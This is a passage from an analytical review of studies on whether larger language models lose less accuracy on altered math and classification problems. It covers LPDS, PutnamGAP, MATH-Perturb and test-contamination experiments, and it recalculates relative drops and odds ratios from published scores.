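The trend reverses when another model rewrites the reasoning in different words. The larger models then lose the most compared with the control and score no higher than the 7-billion-parameter model. Von Recum and colleagues found that the rewriting removes expressions of doubt such as "wait", and that the models then continue in the same confident style and check their work less. Some of the rewriting also changed the content, since GPT-5.1 judged 7% of a sample of the mathematical versions not equivalent to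 the originals. That is too little to explain a loss of 16 to 18 points on its own, unless the changes in content were concentrated in early cuts.

### Larger models that follow the wrong thread

An earlier experiment found a stronger reversal. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted text at the start of a model's reasoning. In one example, they inserted reasoning about photosynthesis after a question about a polynomial. They tested R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming.

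Without an insertion, every model scored above 70%, and accuracy rose with size. With the first tenth of such an irrelevant text inserted, the smallest model scored about 1.3 times as high as the largest. The largest model therefore lost more accuracy and ended below the smallest, which makes it less robust on every measure. Yang and colleagues saw the same tendency in two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. With the full irrelevant text inserted, the R1-Distill models all did about equally badly.

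When asked directly, the larger models were better than the smaller ones at judging whether a given piece of reasoning addressed the question, so an inability to recognise irrelevant text does not explain their failures. In 28 of the 30 failures that Yang and colleagues inspected, the 70-billion-parameter model continued in the style of the inserted text. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped a little but did not remove the reversed trend.

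The two studies' results may differ because the models had done different amounts of their own reasoning before the interruption. Von Recum and colleagues also inserted the start of unrelated reasoning. When they cut the original reasoning at 10%, the two larger R1-Distill-Qwen models lost more accuracy than the two smaller ones. After a cut at 30%, the larger two lost only 2.2 and 1.3 points, while the smallest lost 5.4. The timing mattered much more for EXAONE Deep 32B, whose accuracy after such an interruption was 49% with a cut at 10% and 80% with a cut at 90%. After a correct step at either point, its accuracy was more than 99%.

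## Models of similar size from different families

Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are almost the same size, but on versions of school problems chosen to be hard for each model, Qwen solved 81% and Llama 72%. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored only about 5 points higher than the 7B. These results come from *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026), which tested three sizes from each family and so gives a rough idea of how much size and family each affect the score.

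Mirzadeh and colleagues filled in the GSM-Symbolic templates at random, which can miss the rare combinations of names and numbers that make a model fail. Mondorf and colleagues search for those combinations instead. Their search, called logic-preserving difficulty scaling (LPDS), changes only what goes into the blanks, so the method of solution stays the same. They used 100 templates each from GSM-Symbolic, FinChain (financial problems) and EngTrace (engineering problems).

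### How LPDS finds hard versions

LPDS needs a difficulty score that it can calculate for any version of a problem. The score measures how far a model's answer strays from answers that the same model got right:

1. Collect 200 versions of a template that the model answers correctly.
2. For each answer, take the model's internal state at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. This is a list of several thousand numbers for each token. Average it over all the tokens of the answer.
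3. Fit a many-dimensional bell curve to the 200 averages, with centre *μ* and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the averages vary in each direction.
4. Let the model answer a new version, calculate its average state *h*, and take the distance from the centre:

*D* = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)

In one dimension, *D* would be the squared number of standard deviations from the centre, so an answer three standard deviations away would score 9. The formula predicts errors fairly well without using the correct answer to the new version. When Llama 3.1 8B got one version of a template wrong and another right, the version it got wrong scored higher 80% of the time on GSM-Symbolic, 74% on FinChain and 78% on EngTrace, compared with 50% expected by chance.

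The search starts from one version of a problem and runs for 15 rounds. Each round has five steps:

1. Change one blank at a time in every version on the current shortlist, discard results that break the template's conditions, and add some random versions.
2. Give each candidate a cheap score, which applies the same kind of distance to the question's text and needs no answer from the model.
3. Choose 16 candidates for each version on the shortlist, about 60% by the cheap score and the rest at random.
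4. Let the model answer these candidates and calculate *D*.
5. Keep the 16 versions with the highest *D* as the new shortlist.

One template is about a girl who writes out an alphabet several times, writes part of it once more, and then rewrites everything. Qwen 2.5 7B solved a version with a low score, which named the Arabic script and gave its 28 letters. On a version with a medium score, it set up the problem correctly but added 216, 12 and 228 to get 356 instead of 456. On the version with a high score, it answered 1,014 instead of 494. That version mentioned only "the alphabet" and left out the number of letters, which the easier versions gave, although most readers would know it.

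### Results by size and family

Mondorf and colleagues divide the versions that the search visited into 20 equal groups by difficulty. They then plot accuracy across the groups and report the area under the curve on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | FinChain | EngTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.90 | 0.78 | – |
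| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.86 | 0.82 | – |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 0.86 | 0.81 | – |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 0.89 | – | – |

Smaller models generally score lower, as Mondorf and colleagues conclude, but scores also vary a lot by family among small models. At 7 or 8 billion parameters, Qwen leads Llama by 0.11 on GSM-Symbolic and by about 0.2 on the other two sets. On FinChain, Qwen 2.5 7B scores close to Llama 3.1 70B, which has nine times as many parameters. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, beats both of the larger Qwen models on GSM-Symbolic.

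This area, which Mondorf and colleagues call a robustness score, measures accuracy. Because the 20 groups are equal in size, it is close to the share of all visited versions that the model solves. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has a score of 0.71 and an error rate of 28.4%. Qwen's lead on FinChain and EngTrace could therefore come from better finance and engineering skills rather than greater robustness. The templates in those benchmarks are not based on original problems, so there is no original accuracy from which to calculate a drop.

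Llama 3.1 8B solves 86 of the 100 original problems in GSM-Symbolic but only 71.6% of the altered versions, a loss of 14.4 points, or 17% of its score. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 81.0% of the altered versions it was tested on, so it would have lost as many points only if it had solved about 95% of the originals. Llama 3.1 70B drops by 2.3%, from about 92% to 90%, so it is more robust than the 8B model on every measure, including the odds ratio (about 0.75, compared with 0.41 for the 8B model).

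The order of the families reverses among the largest models. Qwen 2.5 72B drops by 9.0% on the GSM-Symbolic versions, about four times as much as Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen is still slightly ahead on FinChain. No family has a fixed advantage that could be subtracted to isolate the effect of size. Chance may contribute to the reversal, because each original score comes from only 100 problems.

Each model is also tested on its own set of problem versions, and the difficulty score is more accurate for some models than for others. On GSM-Symbolic, it separates right from wrong answers 80% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 76% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A search that uses a less accurate score finds fewer failures, which would make Qwen look somewhat more robust than it is.

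### The worst version instead of the average one

On random versions of the problems, Llama 3.2 3B drops by 9.7% and Qwen 2.5 72B by 2.2%, so the small model looks more than four times as fragile. With the search, the drops are 17.6% and 9.0%, a ratio of about two. The ratio falls because the search adds a similar amount to both drops, which is a larger relative increase for the large model.

These figures are averages over all the problem versions the search visited. If robustness were measured only on the worst version of each problem, the differences between sizes would almost disappear, because the median accuracy on the 16 versions left on the shortlist at the end of the search was 0%.

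Even excellent models fail this standard because the search tries so many versions of each template, up to 15 × 16 × 16 = 3,840. If a model fails on one version in a thousand, and the failures are independent, its chance of failing at least once is 1 − 0.999³⁸⁴⁰, or about 98%. A longer search makes every model look worse, so worst-case results are comparable only when the search effort is the same.

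The hardest 5% of the visited versions are a less extreme test, and size still helps on them. Llama 3.1 8B solves 11% of these versions, Qwen 2.5 7B 18%, and Llama 3.1 70B 42%. Average accuracy is the better guide for someone who expects ordinary variation in questions. The hard cases matter more if a single failure would be serious or if someone can keep trying new versions until the model fails.

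### An audit of ten small models

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared ten instruction-tuned models from seven families, with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters. They kept the questions the same but changed the prompt. For each model, they measured the gap between its best and worst accuracy across four prompts: a plain instruction, an instruction moved ahead of the input, a prompt with three worked examples, and one with no explicit instruction. Each test had 500 questions.

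In the table, a positive correlation means that larger models varied more. The last column is a recalculation from the published spreads without one outlier, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen 7B.

| Test | Task | Rank correlation of size and spread | P value | Without the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Judging film reviews | +0.26 | 0.47 | +0.12 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | +0.47 | 0.17 | +0.38 |
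| AG News | Sorting news by topic | −0.24 | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | +0.02 | 0.97 | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | +0.30 | 0.39 | +0.21 |

The outlier's spread on SST-2 is 91.6 points, so its worst score is 8.4% or lower, although guessing would give about 50%. This is most likely due to the format of its answers. The model writes a long chain of reasoning first, but the experiment cut replies off after 32 tokens and accepted only those in which the whole reply or its last line began with the right letter.

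Karmakar and Chatterjee conclude that parameter count is a poor proxy for robustness in this range. That is sound advice for choosing among these ten models, but it does not show that size has no effect. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be statistically significant. The 95% interval for the SST-2 correlation runs from roughly −0.4 to +0.8. If the true correlation were −0.4, meaning that larger models vary less, a sample of ten models would detect it only about one time in five.

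The study would need more models and a wider range of sizes, since its largest model is less than eight times the size of its smallest. Among the Qwen3 models that Zhuo and colleagues tested with spelling noise, the dense ones alone differ in size by a factor of more than 50. Testing more questions would hardly help, because the intervals for individual spreads are already narrow, at 5 to 12 points for Phi-4-mini on SST-2 and 45 to 55 for Mistral 7B.

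The audit is more informative about families. Moving the instruction ahead of the film review reduced some models' accuracy by almost half and barely affected others. The published scores below are each model's average on the three prompts that keep the instruction next to the input or omit it, followed by its score with the instruction moved. The relative drops and odds ratios are calculated from these scores.

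| Model | Usual position | Instruction moved | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3.2 billion | 84.2% | 62.0% | 22.2 points | 26% | 0.31 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 92.1% | 86.0% | 6.1 points | 7% | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 92.3% | 48.8% | 43.5 points | 47% | 0.08 |
| Mistral, 7.2 billion | 88.4% | 43.4% | 45.0 points | 51% | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 89.7% | 83.2% | 6.5 points | 7% | 0.57 |

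Phi-4-mini and Gemma 3 4B have nearly the same size and starting score, so Phi is far more robust to this change by every measure. Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B are also closely matched, and Qwen is far more robust by every measure. These advantages do not carry over fully to other tasks. On AG News, the same change lowered Phi's score by 34 points and Qwen's by 23. On the two tests with longer questions, the change had little effect on any of the five models.

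The audit includes a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. The larger Gemma 3 model has the wider spread on all five tests, and the larger Llama 3.2 model has the wider spread on three and ties on two. The larger Qwen 2.5 model has the wider spread on two tests and the narrower spread on three. Spreads are measured in points, which favours weak models. The paper gives accuracies for only one model in each pair, so relative drops cannot be calculated for both.

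### Different training within one family

If families differ this much at equal size, training must matter, and developers often train models in the same family differently too. According to Google's report on Gemma 2, Google trained the 27-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens by ordinary next-token prediction. It trained the 9- and 2-billion-parameter models on 8 and 2 trillion tokens by distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities a larger model assigns to each possible next token. The smallest model therefore had less than a sixth as much text as the largest but a richer signal from each token. These differences could shift a robustness trend in either direction.

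The Llama models in the LPDS table also differ in how they were made, so the series' rise from 3 to 8 billion parameters reflects more than size. Meta trained the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens each, and used the largest to improve the smaller ones during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. It made the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by removing parts of the 8-billion model and training what remained on up to 9 trillion tokens, with the outputs of larger Llama models as targets.

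Fine-tuning experiments give some idea of how large these training effects can be. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned four base models, two sizes each from Llama and Qwen3, on the same 48 datasets, with one prompt wording per dataset. They then tested the models on 11 datasets with new kinds of task, using several wordings for each. They scored the answers with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

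Llama 3.2 1B averaged 0.479, with a gap of 0.419 between its best and worst wordings. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.639 and varied considerably less. The 0.6B and 8B Qwen3 models had similar gaps, 0.31 and 0.34, but averaged 0.514 and 0.634. With this shared fine-tuning, size clearly reduced variation between wordings in Llama, while in Qwen3 it mainly raised the average. The training was not quite identical across sizes, because Sadrieh and Štefánik saved computing power by adjusting only a small set of added parameters in the larger models.

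They also trained the models on several wordings of each task. The training schedule that worked best for the small models raised the score on the worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3 0.6B. Several such schedules lowered that score for Llama 3.1 8B.

The content of the training data also matters. *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) compares two models fine-tuned on the same general mixture, one with added arithmetic exercises. On GSM-Symbolic questions, the model without the exercises lost 44.4% and the one with them lost 25.9%. This fits the evidence from Długosz and colleagues that larger numbers account for part of the GSM-Symbolic losses.

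Mondorf and colleagues obtained an even larger effect by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on problem versions it had failed. With their best mixture of easy and hard versions, its accuracy rose from 69.3% to 88.2% on 990 versions from the search and from 86% to 91% on the 100 originals. The gap between the two scores shrank from 17 points to 3, about the same as the drop for Llama 3.1 70B. But the 990 test versions came from 99 templates, and the training data must have included other versions from most of those templates. Some of the improvement probably came from practice on those particular problems, which would not help with new ones.

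Post-training may also change robustness at a fixed size. In the GSM-Symbolic re-run by Długosz and colleagues, the base version of Gemma 2 9B fell from 69.0% to 61.1%, more than twice the drop of the instruction-tuned version. For Mistral 7B, the instruction-tuned version fell more, from 36.0% to 27.5%, while the base version fell from 38.0% to 33.0%. With 100 original questions, neither difference is clearly larger than chance, but both are about as large as many of the differences between sizes in that experiment.

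### Total or active parameters

Whether to measure a mixture-of-experts model by its total or active parameters depends on how size is thought to affect robustness. If larger models lose more accuracy on altered problems because they have memorised more test questions, total parameters are the better measure, since every expert can store information. If they lose less because they process each token more thoroughly, active parameters are more relevant. Experiments have not settled which measure to use. In the spelling tests by Zhuo and colleagues, the largest Qwen3 model's active size predicted its rank when the text contained many typing errors, but not when letters were shuffled.

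Whether size means total or active parameters has large consequences when a series mixes dense and mixture-of-experts models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model with 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active for each token. By total size it belongs beside Qwen 2.5 32B, which has an LPDS score of 0.86 on GSM-Symbolic, and by active size beside Llama 3.2 3B, which has a score of 0.54. The same result could look poor or excellent depending on which measure of size is used.

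Within a family, the choice between total and active parameters matters less if both counts grow together. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion total and 55 billion active parameters, both about 17 times the counts for Nano, so a trend between these two models would have the same slope on either count. In a mixed series, it is safest to report the trend under both counts and treat it as established only if it appears in each.

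### State-space and hybrid models

Almost all the models discussed so far are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back at every earlier token. A state-space model instead carries a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token:

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the current token's representation, *h*ₜ is the summary, and *A*ₜ and *B*ₜ control how much of the old summary is kept and how much of the new token is added. In Mamba, the best-known design of this kind, *A*ₜ and *B*ₜ depend on the current token, so the model can learn to reduce the influence of irrelevant text. Hybrid models combine this mechanism with attention. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a hybrid family that consists mostly of Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with only a few attention layers.

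The fixed summary gives some reason to expect size to affect robustness differently, especially on problems with added irrelevant facts. A small summary might lose a number that the solution needs and that a larger one could hold. But no published study seems to compare how much accuracy state-space or hybrid models of different sizes lose on altered problems.

The closest evidence concerns internal behaviour. In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) studied a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion, one of them trained on SlimPajama, a more carefully filtered dataset. They measured each token's influence, the total effect that a small change to the token would have on its own output and all later ones. They then altered ten short sentences by adding typing errors, substituting synonyms, removing articles and scrambling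 word order.

Typing errors raised average influence by 6.2% in the smallest model. In the SlimPajama model, influence fell by 2% to 7%, depending on the alteration. Mabrok and Zafari interpret a rise as confusion and a fall as successful rejection of noise, and conclude that larger models are less sensitive. Their own results suggest that the training data explains the difference instead, because influence rose in the other 2.8-billion-parameter model but fell in the SlimPajama model, which is the same size. The changes were also about as large in the SlimPajama model as in the smallest model, and the experiment does not show whether models give more correct answers when influence falls.

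## Competition mathematics and memorised originals

Memorised answers could account for more of a model's score on competition problems than on school arithmetic. A strong model can solve most school arithmetic without having seen the questions, but competition problems are much harder, and many have been online for years with full solutions. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) showed how large this effect can get by deliberately training a model on test problems. It uses 522 problems from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, a yearly contest for undergraduates in North America, and includes programs that generate new versions of 100 of them. The programs change the constants and the answer in 37 of the 100, and only the variable names and phrasing in the other 63.

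### Training on the test

The table shows one model's accuracy on the 100 problems before and after fine-tuning on the originals. The drops, the rise in errors and the odds ratios are calculated from the published scores.

| | Originals | Variations | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Rise in errors | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23% | 12% | 11 points | 48% | 14% | 0.46 |
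| After fine-tuning | 80% | 33% | 47 points | 59% | 235% | 0.12 |

After fine-tuning, the model improved on both sets but became less robust on every measure. The fine-tuned version is still the better choice for getting correct answers to new problems, since it solves almost three times as many of them.

If the model solves the originals it has not memorised at the same rate as the variations, the memorised share of the originals is (*A* − *B*) / (1 − *B*), where *A* is its accuracy on the originals and *B* is its accuracy on the variations. This gives about 13% before fine-tuning and 70% after. The 70% is probably too low, because a remembered answer is still correct for the 63 variations in which only names and wording changed. Part of the rise in *B* from 12% to 33% may therefore also be recall.

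Gulati and colleagues do not name the model, but its starting scores match those of an R1-Distill-Qwen model. Because the experiment tested only one model, it can't show whether a larger one would have memorised more.

### Do larger models gain more from questions they have seen?

Schaeffer and colleagues have the cleanest evidence on memorised originals. They trained small models on data to which they had added copies of the test problems from MATH, a set of American high-school competition problems. They trained a separate model for each combination of five sizes (34 to 344 million parameters) and nine numbers of copies, from 0 to 3,162. Accuracy on the original problems stayed near zero up to about 10 copies and jumped at around 100. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, accuracy fell back to almost zero at every model size.

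Models this small cannot do competition mathematics, so nearly their whole score on the originals is memorised. A larger model that has memorised more therefore loses more points when the problems are altered, while the relative drop is close to 100% at any size. Even rewording the problems removed the benefit of memorisation, so these models had learned particular strings of text and could not recognise the same problem in other words.

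Commercial models differ from these in how much other text they are trained on. Schaeffer and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter in the main experiment and up to 320 in a further one. The extra text diluted the effect of the planted copies, and did so more readily in larger models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, which is almost 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model but only 37 for the 405-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's ratio is far above the range Schaeffer and colleagues tested, while the larger model's is near the bottom of it.

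*Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar experiment on machine translation with larger models, of 1 and 8 billion parameters. It measures quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. Ten copies of the test sentences with their translations raised the smaller model's English-to-German score from 21.7 to 25.6 and the larger model's from 31.0 to 40.6. The larger model gained more in all 13 language pairs, both in points and as a share of its original score.

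At commercial sizes, the evidence is only correlational. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, searched the training data of Meta's first Llama models (7 to 65 billion parameters) and EleutherAI's Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion) for text overlapping with 13 benchmarks. They estimated the benefit of contamination as a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark minus its accuracy on the questions without substantial overlap. Larger models benefited more in about half the combinations of family and benchmark, including Llama on GSM8K and MATH.

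Larger Llama models benefited less from contamination on four easier benchmarks, such as the trivia test TriviaQA. Singh and colleagues suggest that these models already score so high that they have little left to gain. The Pythia models showed no measurable benefit on GSM8K or MATH, although much of both benchmarks overlapped with their training data. Overlapping questions may also be easier than the rest for other reasons, and this method would count that difference as a benefit of contamination.

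All three studies suggest that larger models benefit more from having test questions in their training data if their scores have room to rise, although greater skill on unseen problems can offset this.

### Pairs of models on Putnam-AXIOM

Gulati and colleagues also tested models as released, without adding any contamination of their own. Their results include four pairs of models from one family. Each model has a score on the 100 originals and an average score over five sets of variations. The brackets show the relative drop, calculated from the scores.

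| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, base (2 and 7 billion) | 5% → 3% (40%) | 7% → 6% (14%) |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned (2 and 7 billion) | 2% → 0% (100%) | 11% → 2% (82%) |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 6% → 7% (a gain of 17%) | 11% → 6% (45%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (size not stated, and 32 billion) | 23% → 12% (48%) | 33% → 24% (27%) |

The larger model has the smaller relative drop in three of the four pairs, but the numbers are too small to support a trend. In the Llama pair, where the order reverses, one model got five fewer questions right and the other got one more. Even in the Qwen pair, the drops of 11 and 9 points each have a standard error of up to about 5 or 6 points.

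The relative drop for OpenAI's o1-preview depends heavily on the baseline. In the paper's abstract, the drop is 46.8%, relative to the model's score of 41.9% on all 522 problems. In the table of paired scores, the model falls from 51% to 43%, a drop of 16%.

### Renamed variables and changed settings in PutnamGAP

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) gives more precise results from a larger test based on the same competition. Its dataset, PutnamGAP, contains five versions of each of the 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. Four of the versions are meaning-preserving perturbations, which only rename the variables and parameters. A radius *r* can become "radius", an unrelated noun such as "monument", a misleading name such as "perimeterlength" or a random string such as "qzxwvtnp".

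The fifth version, the kernel variant, changes the setting and the answer but is meant to keep the plan of the proof. In one original problem, a buoy consists of a cylinder and two cones, and the solver must maximise its volume for a fixed surface area. The answer is a height of 2√5/5, or about 0.89, times the radius. The kernel variant has a single cone of half the height and a different rule for which surfaces count. The solver can still express surface area and volume in terms of *r* and *h*, eliminate one of them and differentiate, but the algebra is messier because the answer, a height of about 1.55 times the radius, now comes from a cubic equation.

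The next table covers every pair or series from one developer in the main test of 18 models. The model sizes are undisclosed, so each group follows the order of the product range, with the presumably smaller model first. The scores and absolute drops are as published, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Model | Original | Random names | Relative drop | Kernel | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Odds ratio, kernel |
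|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19.8% | 15.1% | 24% | 6.6% | 13.2 points | 67% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8% | 37.6% | 12% | 27.6% | 15.2 points | 36% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 72.9% | 7% | 63.5% | 14.9 points | 19% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 8.8% | 6.6% | 25% | 6.8% | 2.0 points | 23% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.6% | 25.1% | 12% | 19.2% | 9.4 points | 33% | 0.59 |
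| GPT-4.1 | 24.9% | 22.6% | 9% | 14.8% | 10.1 points | 41% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.3% | 3.2% | 26% | 1.7% | 2.6 points | 60% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 4.7% | 28% | 3.0% | 3.4 points | 52% | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 18.1% | 21% | 11.1% | 11.9 points | 52% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 21.4% | 19% | 13.8% | 12.7 points | 48% | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | 41.5% | 40.4% | 3% | 29.1% | 12.4 points | 30% | 0.58 |
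| o3 | 51.5% | 46.8% | 9% | 38.6% | 12.9 points | 25% | 0.59 |

The other six models have no partner from the same family. Grok 4's accuracy falls from 60.1% on the original problems to 45.5% on the kernel variants (a relative drop of 24%), Qwen3's from 28.2% to 14.9% (47%), Kimi K2's from 27.2% to 12.8% (53%), Llama 4's from 15.7% to 7.3% (54%), DeepSeek-Prover's from 15.5% to 9.2% (41%) and Mistral's from 5.5% to 3.9% (29%).

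Gemini 2.5 is the only series with a trend clearly larger than chance. Its relative drop on the kernel variants shrinks from 67% for Flash-Lite to 36% for Flash and 19% for Pro, and each step is more than three standard errors. Flash-Lite also has a clearly worse odds ratio than Flash, though Flash and Pro hardly differ on that measure. In GPT-4.1, the relative drop instead grows with size, from 23% for nano to 41% for the full model. But nano's drop of 2 points is not statistically significant, and the full model's relative drop is only about one standard error above mini's. The differences within the other pairs are also small enough to be noise.

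Random names show a similar pattern in Gemini, with relative drops of 24%, 12% and 7%. But the odds ratios are all between 0.72 and 0.81, so a small, equal increase in difficulty for all three models would explain most of this pattern.

A later check on a sample of 100 problems added two DeepSeek models. V4-Pro fell from 56.6% on the original problems to 32.9% on the kernel problems across 76 usable pairs, a relative drop of 42%. V4-Flash, presumably the smaller model, fell from an average of 42.5% to 19.9% over three runs on 87 pairs, a relative drop of 53%. With so few problems, the difference between the two relative drops is well within sampling error.

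Hao and colleagues conclude that the extra loss on kernel variants "does not close with model strength". This is true when the loss is measured in points, but as a share of the original score, Gemini 2.5 Pro loses less than a third as much as Flash-Lite.

### How much of the kernel loss is added difficulty?

A language model was given both versions of each problem with solutions, but no test results, and rated 487 of the kernel variants harder than their originals, 27 easier and 537 equally difficult. On those 537, the average accuracy of the 18 models fell 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%. The average fall over all 1,051 problems was about 10 points, so accuracy on the other 514 must have fallen by roughly 17 points, from about 35% to 19%. Most of the kernel loss therefore comes from problems that probably became harder. This may partly explain the Gemini trend, since smaller models also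 lost a larger share of their score when Mirzadeh and colleagues made school problems harder by adding clauses.

Memorisation is a less obvious explanation here than in the fine-tuning experiment. Hao and colleagues took most of the older problems from scanned books and argue that accurate digital copies were not in the usual web crawls. Gulati and colleagues, by contrast, assume that internet training data probably includes Putnam questions. Neither group searched the training data of the models it tested.

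Individual answers were also unstable. Pooled over all models, about a third of the correct answers to the original problems became wrong after renaming, although the net loss was only a few points. Since each model answered each version once, much of this instability is probably ordinary variation between attempts rather than an effect of the new names.

### A method applied where it no longer fits

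When an altered problem has new numbers or keeps the original proof plan, the usual method for that type of problem still works, so a model can solve it without checking that the method applies. A hard perturbation makes the usual method fail, so a model that skips this check gets the answer wrong.

For MATH-Perturb, Huang and colleagues had 12 doctoral students write a simple and a hard variant of each of 279 problems from the most difficult level of MATH. The original solution method still works for the simple variants but not for the hard ones. The table shows eight of the 18 models tested, with drops and odds ratios calculated from the published scores.

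| Model | Original | Simple | Hard | Relative drop, simple | Relative drop, hard | Odds ratio, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | −1% | 17% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 0% | 18% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 2% | 15% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 3% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% | 12% | 54% | 0.26 |
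| Claude 3 Opus | 41.9% | 41.9% | 26.5% | 0% | 37% | 0.50 |
| NuminaMath 7B | 43.7% | 40.1% | 17.2% | 8% | 61% | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 14% | 73% | 0.19 |

Huang and colleagues highlight drops of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking between the simple and hard variants. Measured from the original problems instead, the drops are 15.8 and 14.3 points, so they differ less between the two models.

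The 18 models include no proper size series. The closest is the pair o1-mini and o1-preview, whose scores fall by almost the same proportion. Across developers, the nine open models, with at most 13 billion parameters, lose 42% to 73% of their score on the hard problems, while the nine closed models lose 15% to 41%. Different starting scores do not fully explain this gap. Qwen2.5-Math 7B starts slightly above GPT-4 Turbo but ends 7 points below it, and NuminaMath 7B starts slightly above Claude 3 Opus but ends 9 points below it.

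The results could reflect training data as well as size, because several of the small models specialise in mathematics. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from the training half of MATH, which developers may freely use, and 115 from the test half. MetaMath 13B, whose training data was built partly from the training half, solves 32% of the originals from that half but only 5% of those from the test half. On the simple variants, which change the numbers, it solves 7% and 8%, so its advantage on familiar problems disappears. Llama 3.1 8B solves 45% of the training-half originals and 24% of the test-half originals, compared with 35% and 26% of their simple variants. No closed model scores more than 5 points higher on originals from the training half than on those from the test half. The strongest signs of memorisation in this test are therefore in small models, even though larger models gain more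 from the same exposure.

Some errors on the hard problems show a model applying a learned method. One original problem is to find all integers *n* with ⌊*n*²/4⌋ − ⌊*n*/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down, and the only solution is 5. In the altered version, 9 replaces 4 and 3 replaces 2 inside the brackets, and the task is to find the smallest solution, which is 10. The model o1-mini gave both 10 and 13, as though it still had to find all solutions. It was right in 15 of 20 further attempts and made the same mistake in the other five.

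Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from o1-mini and 20 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed 40% and 25% of them, respectively, to memorisation. If these rates held across all failures on the hard set, memorisation would account for failures on about 9% of the problems for o1-mini but about 15% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fails far more often. Word-for-word recitation was rare. More often, models ignored a changed condition and solved the original problem.

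Huang and colleagues also gave models the original problem and its solution as a worked example. This helped nearly all of them on the simple variants. On the hard variants, it corrected some answers and made others wrong. For the large closed models, the newly wrong answers equalled 18% to 40% of the errors made without the example, compared with 4% to 15% for the small open ones. If both groups' figures are shares of earlier errors, they are not a fair test of whether larger models are easier to mislead, because weaker models have fewer correct answers to lose and more errors to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B solves only 10% of the hard problems, so its figure could not exceed 11% even if the example made every correct answer wrong.

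### A rephrasing check with almost no drop

Altering hard problems does not always measurably lower scores. In *MATHCONSTRUCT*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) collected 121 olympiad-level problems that ask for a mathematical object, such as a 10-by-10 matrix of rank at most 3 with zeros on the diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. A program checks whether the proposed object meets the conditions. To look for contamination, they had GPT-4o rewrite the problem statements and compared the scores of 12 models on both wordings.

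The scores were nearly the same. Only o1-mini's score changed noticeably, falling 4.0 points, with an interval of ±3.6 points. This loss is not statistically significant after a correction for testing 12 models.

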